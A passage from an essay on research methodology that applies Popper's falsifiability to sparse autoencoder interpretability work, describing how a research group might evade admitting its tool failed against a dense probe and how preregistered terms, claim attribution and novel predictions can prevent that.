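Even with good terms, a group can avoid admitting that its tool failed. It can decline to run the test, so the terms should count a missing result as a failure. It can run several versions and report the best, so the terms should also fix the number of attempts. It can say that the SAE that failed wasn't a proper one, or that a quite different method that succeeded was an SAE, so the group has to define the tool by its core assumption and not by its name. Popper noticed a related problem in psychoanalysis, where concepts such as ambivalence made it hard to agree on what would refute a theory. Explaining a failure by saying "the SAE captures a related concept" can have the same effect.

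A group can also evade a test by letting its members make different claims. One member might promise better detection, another might promise discovery, and a third might say only that the research is interesting. If detection doesn't improve, the other two can truthfully say they never promised it would. The group should therefore record who makes each claim.

The terms can still change. Suppose the team finds in 2027 that a tenth of the unfamiliar prompts have the wrong labels. It should correct them before scoring anything, or have someone correct them who doesn't know which method each correction favours. It must also use the corrected labels for the dense probe. A flaw that people notice only after their side has lost may be real, but they should ask whether they would have looked for it if they had won.

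A revision is harder to judge when the failure itself suggested it. Proposing Vulcan was as legitimate as proposing Neptune, even though Vulcan turned out not to exist, because others could look for the planet and fail to find it. It would have been illegitimate to keep proposing planets too small or too close to the sun for anyone to see.

The same rule works for SAEs. Suppose a design scores 0.95 and loses to the probe, and its builders then say that harmful intent is spread over a curved surface in the activations rather than along a few directions. They may be right. To earn another attempt, they should predict something that the old claim did not. For example, they could predict that groups of latents will beat the probe where single latents lost, and that this advantage will disappear for concepts that do lie along one direction. They should record the first failure next to the new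 claim. They should also accept the forfeit they agreed to, because it was for the claim that failed. If the new claim is good, they can request funding for it.
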